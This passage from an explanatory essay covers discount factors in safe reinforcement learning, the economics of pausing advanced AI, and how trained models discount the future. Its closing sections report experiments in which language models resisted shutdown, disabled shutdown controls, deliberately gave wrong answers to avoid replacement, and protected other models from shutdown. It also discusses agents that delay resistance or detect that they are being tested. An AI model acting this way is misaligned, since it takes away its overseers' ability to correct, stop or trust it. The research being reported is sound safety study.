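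*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies this default separately to each action in each state. The designers choose a minimum number of examples. If the data contain at least that many examples of an action in a given state, the algorithm may change how often the new policy takes that action there. Otherwise, the new policy takes it as often as the baseline does.

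Suppose operators have almost always run a set of identical pumps gently. Their records contain 12 hard runs, none of which broke a pump. An ordinary learner might conclude that running a pump hard doubles the reward at no risk. But if each hard run actually has a 10% chance of breaking the pump, there is a 28% chance that 12 hard runs break none. With a minimum of 100 examples, the algorithm keeps the operators' habits until it has seen 100 hard runs, and the chance that none of those breaks a pump is about 0.003%.

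The minimum number of examples has to rise with γ. Sampling errors in estimated probabilities usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples, while the error the designers can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. A horizon ten times longer can therefore require 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee. If the data set is fixed, designers who use a higher γ should keep more of the baseline.

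Another method applies the default to the policy as a whole. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), an algorithm learns a policy that can leave some cases to the baseline. It then uses separate data to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the policy's gain over the baseline, and adopts the policy only if that estimate is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the algorithm adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

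"Safe" in this literature means no worse than the baseline. If the operators run a pump hard once in every thousand steps, a policy that copies them will eventually break it, just as they would. The algorithm can also fail to ever improve on a poor baseline. If the operators have always left a pump idle, the data contain no examples of running it, so the algorithm will leave it idle as well. An agent that can consult an advisor, like Kosoy's, avoids this second problem if the advisor occasionally takes a good action.

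*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks that learn while they act. It proves that, under certain conditions, performance keeps improving if each new policy stays close enough to the current one. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or exceeded standard methods such as PPO. But its baseline changes with every update, so after many small changes the policy may be far from the routine the designers originally trusted.

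### Fallbacks that come with a guarantee

Designers can also justify a fallback without comparing discounted values, on the grounds that it is certain or nearly certain to reach its goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a wrapper that chooses between two controllers at every step. One is a fallback that reliably brings a system to a goal, such as holding a pendulum upright, but may do so inefficiently. The other is a trained policy that usually performs better but is not guaranteed to reach the goal.

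The wrapper uses the trained policy's critic, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. It stores a benchmark, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state. Whenever the current estimate exceeds the benchmark by at least a fixed amount, the trained policy acts and the estimate becomes the new benchmark. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the trained policy is sometimes chosen at random instead, with a probability that shrinks over time fast enough to keep the expected number of these random choices finite. Once the system reaches the goal, the fallback normally takes over.

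If the critic's estimates have an upper limit, the benchmark can rise only a finite number of times. The random turns also end, so the fallback acts alone from some point on. Malaniya and colleagues prove that the wrapped system therefore reaches the goal in the long run with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback. In tests on four simulated control tasks, the wrapper could perform well while achieving the highest possible observed rate of reaching the goal.

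The theorem does not depend on any particular discount factor, but a higher one can delay the final switch to the fallback. If the reward is at most 1 per step, a natural upper limit for the critic is 1/(1 − γ). If the benchmark starts at 0 and has to rise by at least 1 each time, it can rise at most 100 times at γ = 0.99 and at most 10,000 times at γ = 0.9999.

The guarantee also requires the fallback to work from every state, which is a demanding condition. This rules out most traps in advance, because the fallback can recover from any state the trained policy reaches. Malaniya and colleagues say their wrapper does not prevent safety violations on the way to the goal.

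*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) addresses both problems by restricting the agent to states from which a backup policy can still rescue it. The backup policy must bring the system, within a fixed time and without an accident, into a small set of states where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Before each action, a final layer of the agent's network calculates what the backup policy could do afterwards. If the proposed action would make a safe return impossible, the layer replaces it with the nearest acceptable one.

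This guarantee holds for any policy the agent learns, whatever its discount factor, as long as the agent starts from a recoverable state and the designers know how the system moves. Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a loop passing above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. It never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test flights. Every flight was unsafe when they removed the safety layer after training. Adding the layer only after training kept every flight safe, but the quadrotor followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately.

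A better fallback also let the agent do more. The quadrotor could recover from 84% of relevant states with a learned backup policy, compared with 60% with a hand-designed one. Its average position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres, because it could fly closer to the ceiling and still recover.

The backup policy is trained with its own discount factor, β, which does not affect which states count as recoverable. The policy earns βᴺ if it reaches the safe set in N steps without an accident, and 0 if it fails. A recovery that takes 50 steps is worth about 0.005 at β = 0.9 and 0.61 at β = 0.99, so a lower β strengthens the preference for quick recoveries but never makes failure better than a slow one. Yun and colleagues prove that, for every β strictly between 0 and 1, the best achievable value is positive exactly when a safe recovery exists.

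That result assumes that the system's movements involve no chance. Suppose one route back takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while another takes 50 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. The slower route has the higher discounted value only if β is above about 0.998, so a backup policy with a lower β would choose the more dangerous route. This is the same trade-off as with a pause that reduces risk.

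## Whether a patient society should delay advanced AI

The choice between carrying on and falling back also arises for a whole society, with a pause in AI development as the fallback. Economists usually describe a society's patience by a yearly discount rate, ρ. Wellbeing t years from now has the weight e^(−ρt), so the yearly discount factor γ is e^(−ρ). A rate of 3% corresponds to a γ of about 0.97 and an effective horizon of about 34 years. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to a γ of 0.999 and a horizon of 1,000 years. (These rates apply to wellbeing. Rates for money are usually higher, because they also allow for people becoming richer and gaining less from each extra dollar.)

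### The price of a percentage point

In the 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Bostrom reasoned that an advanced civilisation could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would take up less than 1% of its time.

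Suppose a delay raises the chance of survival from p to p + 0.01, and only what happens after advanced AI arrives has any value. The longest worthwhile delay is then ln(1 + 0.01/p)/ρ years, which follows from solving the earlier pause formula for time.

| Yearly discount rate | Survival rises from 99% to 100% | Survival rises from 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 months | 3 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 95 years |
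| One in a billion | 10 million years | 95 million years |

Bostrom's figure therefore needs a discount rate of about one in a billion per year, unless survival is very unlikely to begin with.

At a 3% annual discount rate, the wellbeing of a person living 100 years from now counts for 5% as much as that of a person living today, and after 500 years it counts for less than a millionth as much. Those who think future people count equally can still discount for the chance that humanity will no longer exist, which adds to ρ just as a hazard lowers γ. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons may reduce this by a factor of 10 or 100.

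When survival is already likely, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth about 1% of humanity's expected lifespan. For that gain, a society with no other reason to discount would accept a delay of 3,000 years if the expected lifespan is 300,000 years, but only 30 years if it is 3,000.

### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might end the world. In the main example, each year of use adds 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which any survivors keep the higher consumption forever. The discount rate then cancels out, as it did for the single gamble.

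Whether a patient society should delay advanced AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions with a curvature parameter, called θ here. When θ = 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit, but when θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling.

Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people become richer. Running the AI is worthwhile until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example. With log utility, that takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, and the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ = 2, the society stops after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, the target ratio falls to 5, which is below today's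 ratio of about six, so the society never starts, even with log utility.

With θ = 2, an AI that brought infinite consumption immediately would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Jones finds that much larger risks become acceptable if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth arrives over time, so the discount rate matters. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI and, in their main example, by 30% a year with it. They try discount rates (ρ) from 0.2% to 5% and values of θ from 0.7 to 2. With ρ = 3% and θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, society should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) With log utility, it should accept a risk of up to 45%.

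| Yearly discount rate | Tolerable risk, log utility | Tolerable risk, θ = 1.5 | θ = 1.5, with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 4% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 12% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 16% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their results for log utility support this, but those for θ = 1.5 mostly show the opposite. With log utility, faster growth keeps adding value, and a patient society gives those later gains more weight. With θ = 1.5, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. AI gets them there sooner, which matters less to a patient society.

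The very low figures for θ = 1.5 also depend on how Growiec and Prettner scale consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. Utility is then within 0.5% of its ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with Jones's ratio of six in place of 430 and everything else unchanged, which raises the tolerable risk at 3% from 0.28% to 16%.

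In the same model, suppose a pause would eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction while the economy keeps growing at its ordinary rate. At a discount rate of 3%, the longest worthwhile pause is about 8 years with log utility, and about 26 years with θ = 1.5 and Jones's value of life. At 0.2%, it is about 60 years with log utility. With θ = 1.5, a society discounting at 0.2% would accept a pause of any length, because it would rather have no advanced AI than take a 10% risk of extinction.

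### The interests of people alive now

Many people alive today would die during a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

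If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting can be better. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so r is about 0.105. Without discounting, the threshold is 18.6%. At a discount rate of 3%, it is 15.1%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the corresponding waits as 8.1 months and 2.6 years.

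Discounting shortens the delays that Bostrom's 2003 argument supports, but it lengthens the wait in this version of the model, where superintelligence makes lives longer but no better. Discounting reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying at launch. Bostrom notes that discounting shortens the wait instead if life after launch is sufficiently better, because waiting then postpones the better years.

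The next table shows how long it is best to wait before launching, given the same starting risk and rate of progress. Its last column follows the approach of Binder's 2021 forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the risk of launching against a background risk to humanity. The column assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which a successful launch would end. "Far better lives" means that life before the launch has negligible value compared with life after it.

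| Yearly discount rate | People alive now, longer lives only | People alive now, far better lives | Humanity as a whole, far better lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 5 months | 29 years |
| 0.1% | 9 months | 1 month | 23 years |
| 1% | 1.4 years | no wait | 7 years |
| 3% | 2.6 years | no wait | no wait |

A patient society that counts future people delays advanced AI for decades. People alive now do best with a short wait at any of these discount rates, because about 2.5% of them die each year in the model, regardless of how patient they are.

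Whether people alive today may refuse a longer delay is a moral question. Bostrom points out that about 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might save many of them. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for it. But an early launch would also expose every later generation to a risk of never existing, largely for the benefit of the present one.

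Not everyone alive now wants to hurry, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances, though at 58 he is older than most of the people in Bostrom's model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply apparently by Bostrom declines to endorse the focus on existing people as the correct view overall.

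### Whether a pause lowers the risk

A pause may only postpone the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of operating a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. Slower development adds months of operating risk and leaves the risk of advancing unchanged. The extra time makes people safer only if safety researchers use it well.

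Gan models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to cap the risk of catastrophe at about 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. The main scenario is based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

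Safety research has to reduce the final model's risk by a factor of 57 to keep it under the cap. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to it. The regulator allows 30 months in total, so research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed.

In Gan's proposed plan, the lab works only on safety at first and then follows its original development path. The lab's computing power doubles every six months. If it starts a year late, it can therefore follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put more into safety. At the lowest productivity for which one version of this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. (The value of services in a given month rises with the square root of the computing power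 behind them, adjusted for quality.)

Gan does not convert catastrophe risk into lost services, so deciding whether the trade is worthwhile still requires a discount rate and a value of life. A remaining risk of 8% is far above the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner would accept, but only half the 16% that follows from Jones's value of life.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause can go wrong, such as research moving to less careful countries, or computing power accumulating until progress resumes with a dangerous jump. A temporary pause might also become permanent, as with Lattimore and Hutter's agent that always plans to stop one step later. This can happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent, because decision-makers who are neither old nor sick may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then others in the same position will have replaced them. Permanently giving up advanced technology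 would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2003 definition. On that view, a pause that removes one percentage point of AI risk is not worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of lasting forever.

Treating society as a single agent also ignores rivalry between states. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefit of winning, both do best to pause. If the harm is somewhat smaller, a joint pause can hold only if each trusts the other. When the states are evenly matched and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

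### Whether the danger ever passes

Bostrom's figure of ten million years also assumes that humanity will be very safe once it has survived the arrival of advanced AI. Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorems, challenges this assumption in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023). If existential risk is high and stays high, the future is probably short, so surviving the present danger is worth much less.

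Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, with or without AI. Its expected future is then about 550 years. Even without discounting, removing one percentage point of risk now would justify a delay of only about five and a half years. If the risk were one in a hundred per century, the justified delay would be about 100 years. A delay of ten million years would be justified only if the risk fell to about one in a billion per year and stayed there.

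The "time of perils" hypothesis is the claim that risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad considers it questionable. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers one argument for it: as societies become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. A well-behaved superintelligence might also help prevent wars and counter new weapons.

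But later technologies could bring new dangers faster than people learn to control them. Growiec and Prettner add that an AI whose goals can no longer change might fail to respond to dangers that people discover only afterwards. As in the earlier example of a falling hazard, a long future requires the total risk over all later years to be small.

If the lasting danger comes from AI itself, patience strengthens the case against building it. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI-driven growth gradually raises the yearly risk of extinction towards a fixed limit. With θ = 1.5 and 30% growth, a society would accept a limit of about 1 in 11,000 per year if it discounts at 3%, but only about 1 in 620,000 if it discounts at 0.2%.

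## Whether trained AI systems have a discount factor

The arguments about shutdown and advice assume an agent with a known discount factor. For a trained AI system, the only γ anyone can look up is a setting of the training algorithm, which controls how much credit an early action gets for a later reward. The trained system is a network of numerical weights that produces text or actions, and it need not contain this number or behave as if it did.

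### The gamma in the training algorithm

Suppose developers train an agent on separate tasks of 100 steps each, with γ = 1, and nothing the agent does in one task affects the next. An agent that cares only about the current task and one that cares about its total reward over the next century can both earn the highest possible reward, so the rewards don't determine which agent training produces. The two would behave differently only later, for instance if the agent could use the last steps of one task to make the next one easier. The problem Krakovna and Kramar describe, that several goals can fit the same training, therefore also applies to time horizons.

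So training with γ = 1 does not make a system patient over years, and a system trained with a low γ may still plan far ahead. MONA's agents, for example, train with γ = 0 but can learn far-sighted plans when an overseer approves of those plans. Language models also first learn to predict text, without rewards or a γ, and much of that text comes from people who save for retirement or plan for their grandchildren.

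Later stages of language-model training often use little or no discounting. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and training may give it a single reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct. Without discounting, its expected reward is its chance of being right. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave a correct answer a reward of γᴷ, where γ is the discount factor and K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning.

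Suppose a model can reason for 200 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 50 tokens and be right 80% of the time. The longer reasoning earns more if 0.9γ²⁰⁰ exceeds 0.8γ⁵⁰, which requires γ above about 0.9992. If 50 tokens would also give 90% accuracy, the shorter reasoning earns more at any γ below one. Ayoub and colleagues prove the general version for any finite set of policies. With γ close enough to one, the best policy in the set has the highest chance of success and, among policies that tie on this, the shortest successful answers on average. (Such a policy is Blackwell optimal within the set.)

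They trained four models on mathematics problems with and without discounting. These are some of the results.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
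| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

For each model, Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount that shortened answers most without lowering accuracy in training. In a separate test on a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened answers further but could make them less accurate.

This training made the models impatient only in a narrow sense. A γ of 0.9992 per token gives an effective horizon of about 1,250 tokens, which is 25 seconds at 50 tokens a second. This discounting gives a model no reason to prefer money today to money next year. It also doesn't encourage the model to keep running, because the reward arrives when the model ends its answer. In Saklakov's model, by contrast, shutdown ends all reward.

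### Choices about money

Another approach is to ask a trained model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of ten months, for example, money ten months away has a weight of 1/2.

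Mazeika and colleagues then fitted both an exponential curve, which has a constant γ, and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights. GPT-4o's choices followed the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse.

The main analysis excluded models without a consistent discount curve, and such models may be common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also had models choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. A consistent chooser should wait more often when waiting pays more or takes less time. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

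The answers can also depend on who the model is supposed to be. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list, and the models had to name the first choice at which they would wait. The researchers converted the answers to discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, which appear to apply to the whole three-week gap.

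DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when told to be future-oriented or to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. Most of the other models barely responded to instructions about time, and GPT-4o discounted more heavily when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers varied widely.

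The list is also too coarse to measure long-run patience. A model that turns down 19 cents now for 20 cents in three weeks has a three-week discount factor of at least 0.95. Models with constant factors of 0.95 and 1 would both give that answer, though a reward a year away keeps about 41% of its weight at 0.95 and all of it at 1.

### Time preference inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of short-term and long-term choices inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used several methods, including copying internal signals from one run of the model into another to see which ones changed its choice. The methods that targeted preferences all pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the middle and upper part of the network. A simple classifier using the signals at layer 26 distinguished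 short-term from long-term choices with 99.2% accuracy.

Adding a suitable signal at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4, but a slightly stronger signal made the model's writing worse. The same intervention had much less effect at layer 26, even though the preference was easiest to read there, so finding where a model represents time doesn't show which signals control its choices. The researchers could also read from the region how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so it isn't dedicated to time preference.

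On a standard questionnaire about money, the language models discounted less steeply than people, with estimated rates 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate of about 0.013 per day. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses half its weight after about 77 days at the human rate and after more than 200 days at the models' rates. Asking the models to reason step by step made the 4-billion-parameter model discount more steeply and an 8-billion-parameter model less steeply.

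Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-4B could use a deadline. The model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. The model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its preference had stayed stable when the order changed. Of 29 other models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models among them relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

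### If the curve is hyperbolic

Suppose an agent gives money t months away the weight 1/(1 + 0.1t). It values $1,500 in six months at 1,500/1.6, or $937.50, so it prefers $1,000 now. If both payments come 24 months later, the $1,000 is worth $294 to the agent and the $1,500 is worth $375, so it prefers the $1,500.

The two options tie when the smaller payment is two months away. For almost two years, the agent therefore plans to wait for the $1,500, then switches to the smaller payment in the last two months. With a constant monthly factor, the agent would wait if the factor were above about 0.935 and take the smaller payment if it were below, however distant the payments were.

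The same thing can happen with a safe fallback. Suppose a maintenance pause reduces the agent's reward by 1,000 units and prevents a loss of 1,500 units six months later. Two years beforehand, the agent favours the pause, but when the time comes, it would rather keep running. So its agreement to a distant pause is poor evidence that it will accept the pause when it is due.

The theorems that assume a constant γ do not apply directly to such an agent, because its discount factor changes with delay. The weight it gives to future reward is multiplied by about 0.91 over the first month, 0.97 over the month after the second year and 0.99 over the month after the fifth. It therefore has no single γ to compare with a Blackwell threshold or with Saklakov's threshold for takeover.

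The total weight is also infinite. A reward of 1 per month is worth about 20 over the first five years, 48 over the first century and 71 over the first thousand years, and the sum grows without limit. Values therefore cannot be normalised, and running forever has no finite value. A model's choices about delays of up to five years cannot establish whether its discount weights continue this way over longer delays.

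A hyperbolic fit does not prove that a model would reverse its choices. Mazeika and colleagues always made one option available immediately, so their experiment never compared two delayed payments. Fedus and colleagues showed that an agent that does not know how likely it is to survive can produce the same curve and still keep to its plans. A direct test would delay both payments by the same additional time and check whether the model's preference changes.

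### What choices about money leave out

In these experiments, the models have no use for the money and usually no prospect of receiving it. Their answers may describe what a typical person would choose, what a financial adviser would recommend, or what the prompt seems to call for. For example, the patience that Mazyaki and colleagues observed belongs to the role of finance minister, which the model can drop in the next conversation.

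Even for people, money is an imperfect measure of patience. Someone who can borrow at 5% a year should take a guaranteed $1,500 in six months over $1,000 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow more than $1,000 today and repay the loan with the $1,500. A model that has learned standard financial advice would make the same choice whatever its attitude to delay.

Questions about money also don't directly measure how an agent values whatever it may pursue in its work. A coding agent might treat a distant payment as nearly worthless and still work on a program for hours because its instructions say to. Another agent might say that it would wait five years for $3,000 but lose track of its plan within an afternoon. Acting over a long period takes memory, a stable goal, and the ability to predict consequences, and a question with two options tests very little of this.

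There is some evidence that models' stated preferences carry over to their other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and more than 60% of the time the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. But these were single answers, and the test didn't cover plans that a model has to carry out over weeks.

### Experiments on shutdown

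Shutdown tests might reveal more, because they involve actions. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials, meaning they managed to answer later questions anyway.

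An instruction to allow shutdown reduced shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad objects that the experiment covers one harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance comes from one model.

An agent needs hardly any patience to resist shutdown so that it can finish a short task. Suppose the reward for finishing is ten steps away and resisting brings an immediate penalty a tenth as large. Resisting is worthwhile whenever γ¹⁰ is above 0.1, which requires a γ of only about 0.79 and an effective horizon of about five steps. An agent with long-run aims of its own would also have a reason to resist after the task was finished or cancelled.

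Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested part of this. It used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action triggered the shutdown.

| Situation | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
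| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also always complied. When Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that conflicting instructions were a simpler explanation than a drive to survive, but they did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

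In an online reply, one reader objected that stopping a shutdown to complete a task is the kind of instrumental reasoning that worries people. The model may have given explicit instructions more weight in this case. Someone then replied that this narrow reasoning, in which shutdown would interrupt one assigned task, differs from a general tendency to stay on that training might produce. The experiment is good evidence of the narrow kind, which is still a safety problem, but little evidence that the model has a long horizon.

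### Unfinished work or a longer future

Newer experiments mostly support the explanation based on unfinished work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

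In all three settings, the models resisted least when a notice told them that the task had been cancelled. One would expect this of an agent that wants to finish its task, since cancellation leaves nothing to finish. An agent that wanted to keep running for other reasons would lose just as much by stopping after a cancellation as before it. Many of the models' explanations also gave priority to the task or described the work as nearly done, though others expressed doubt that the request was genuine.

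The timing of resistance could in principle help distinguish the two motives. The discounted reward for finishing grows as the end approaches for an agent that wants only to finish, while continuing is worth 1/(1 − γ) at every point for an agent that expects a constant reward forever. The results showed no single pattern. Resistance rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% near the end on the first set of programming tasks, but it peaked in the middle on the second set and barely changed in the developer conversations.

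*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style tasks that each had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which was usually forbidden. In one task, the shortcut was to disable the controls that would shut down a training run. The models took shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 trials. Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 trials to 37 in 210. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference, and adding a threat to its existence lowered the rate by only half a percentage point.

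*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some models respond to what happens to them. The study ran 15 models through 6,944 conversations in which a simulated person left the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to give up access or report its own fault. The models acted to avoid or delay the required outcome in 26.4% of conversations, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

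The model showed such behaviour, and the required outcome did not happen, in 24% of conversations when it faced permanent deletion and in 12% when it faced restrictions instead. Cases in which the model cited its own fate fell from 10% of conversations to 3%, while cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. In another test, models deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of trials when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

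These results are hard to explain by unfinished work alone. The contrast with Google DeepMind's result may come from the instructions, since those researchers told the models that shutdown took priority, while Zhang and colleagues left the decision to the model. Self-preservation doesn't fully explain the models' behavior either, because they defended an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64% of trials and themselves in 51%.

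Some models also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. The prompts did not stress finishing a task. A model that cares only about its own discounted future reward has no obvious reason to do this, whatever its discount factor.

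A preference for restriction over deletion does not reveal a discount factor either, because an agent with almost any γ would rather lose part of its future reward than all of it. A better test would vary the length of a pause. If an agent earns a constant reward when running and nothing when paused, a pause of T days removes a fraction 1 − γᵀ of its discounted reward.

| γ per day | 30-day pause | One-year pause | Deletion |
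|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 26% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 0.3% | 4% | 100% |

An impatient agent would resist a month's pause almost as strongly as deletion, while a very patient one would hardly mind a year's pause. To test a model for this difference, researchers would have to make sure that the pause left no task unfinished, that it was certain to end, and that the model's instructions did not already determine its response.

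Even this test could miss a patient agent, which may accept small interruptions and wait if resistance is more likely to succeed later, as in the earlier example of a delayed takeover. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Other AI models rated how likely the transcripts of Biyani and colleagues were to be evaluations, with 1 meaning certainty. Transcripts based on programming benchmarks averaged at least 0.95, and the developer conversations averaged 0.79. Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only goals given in a model's instructions. A goal acquired in training that extends beyond any single task might lead to more resistance.
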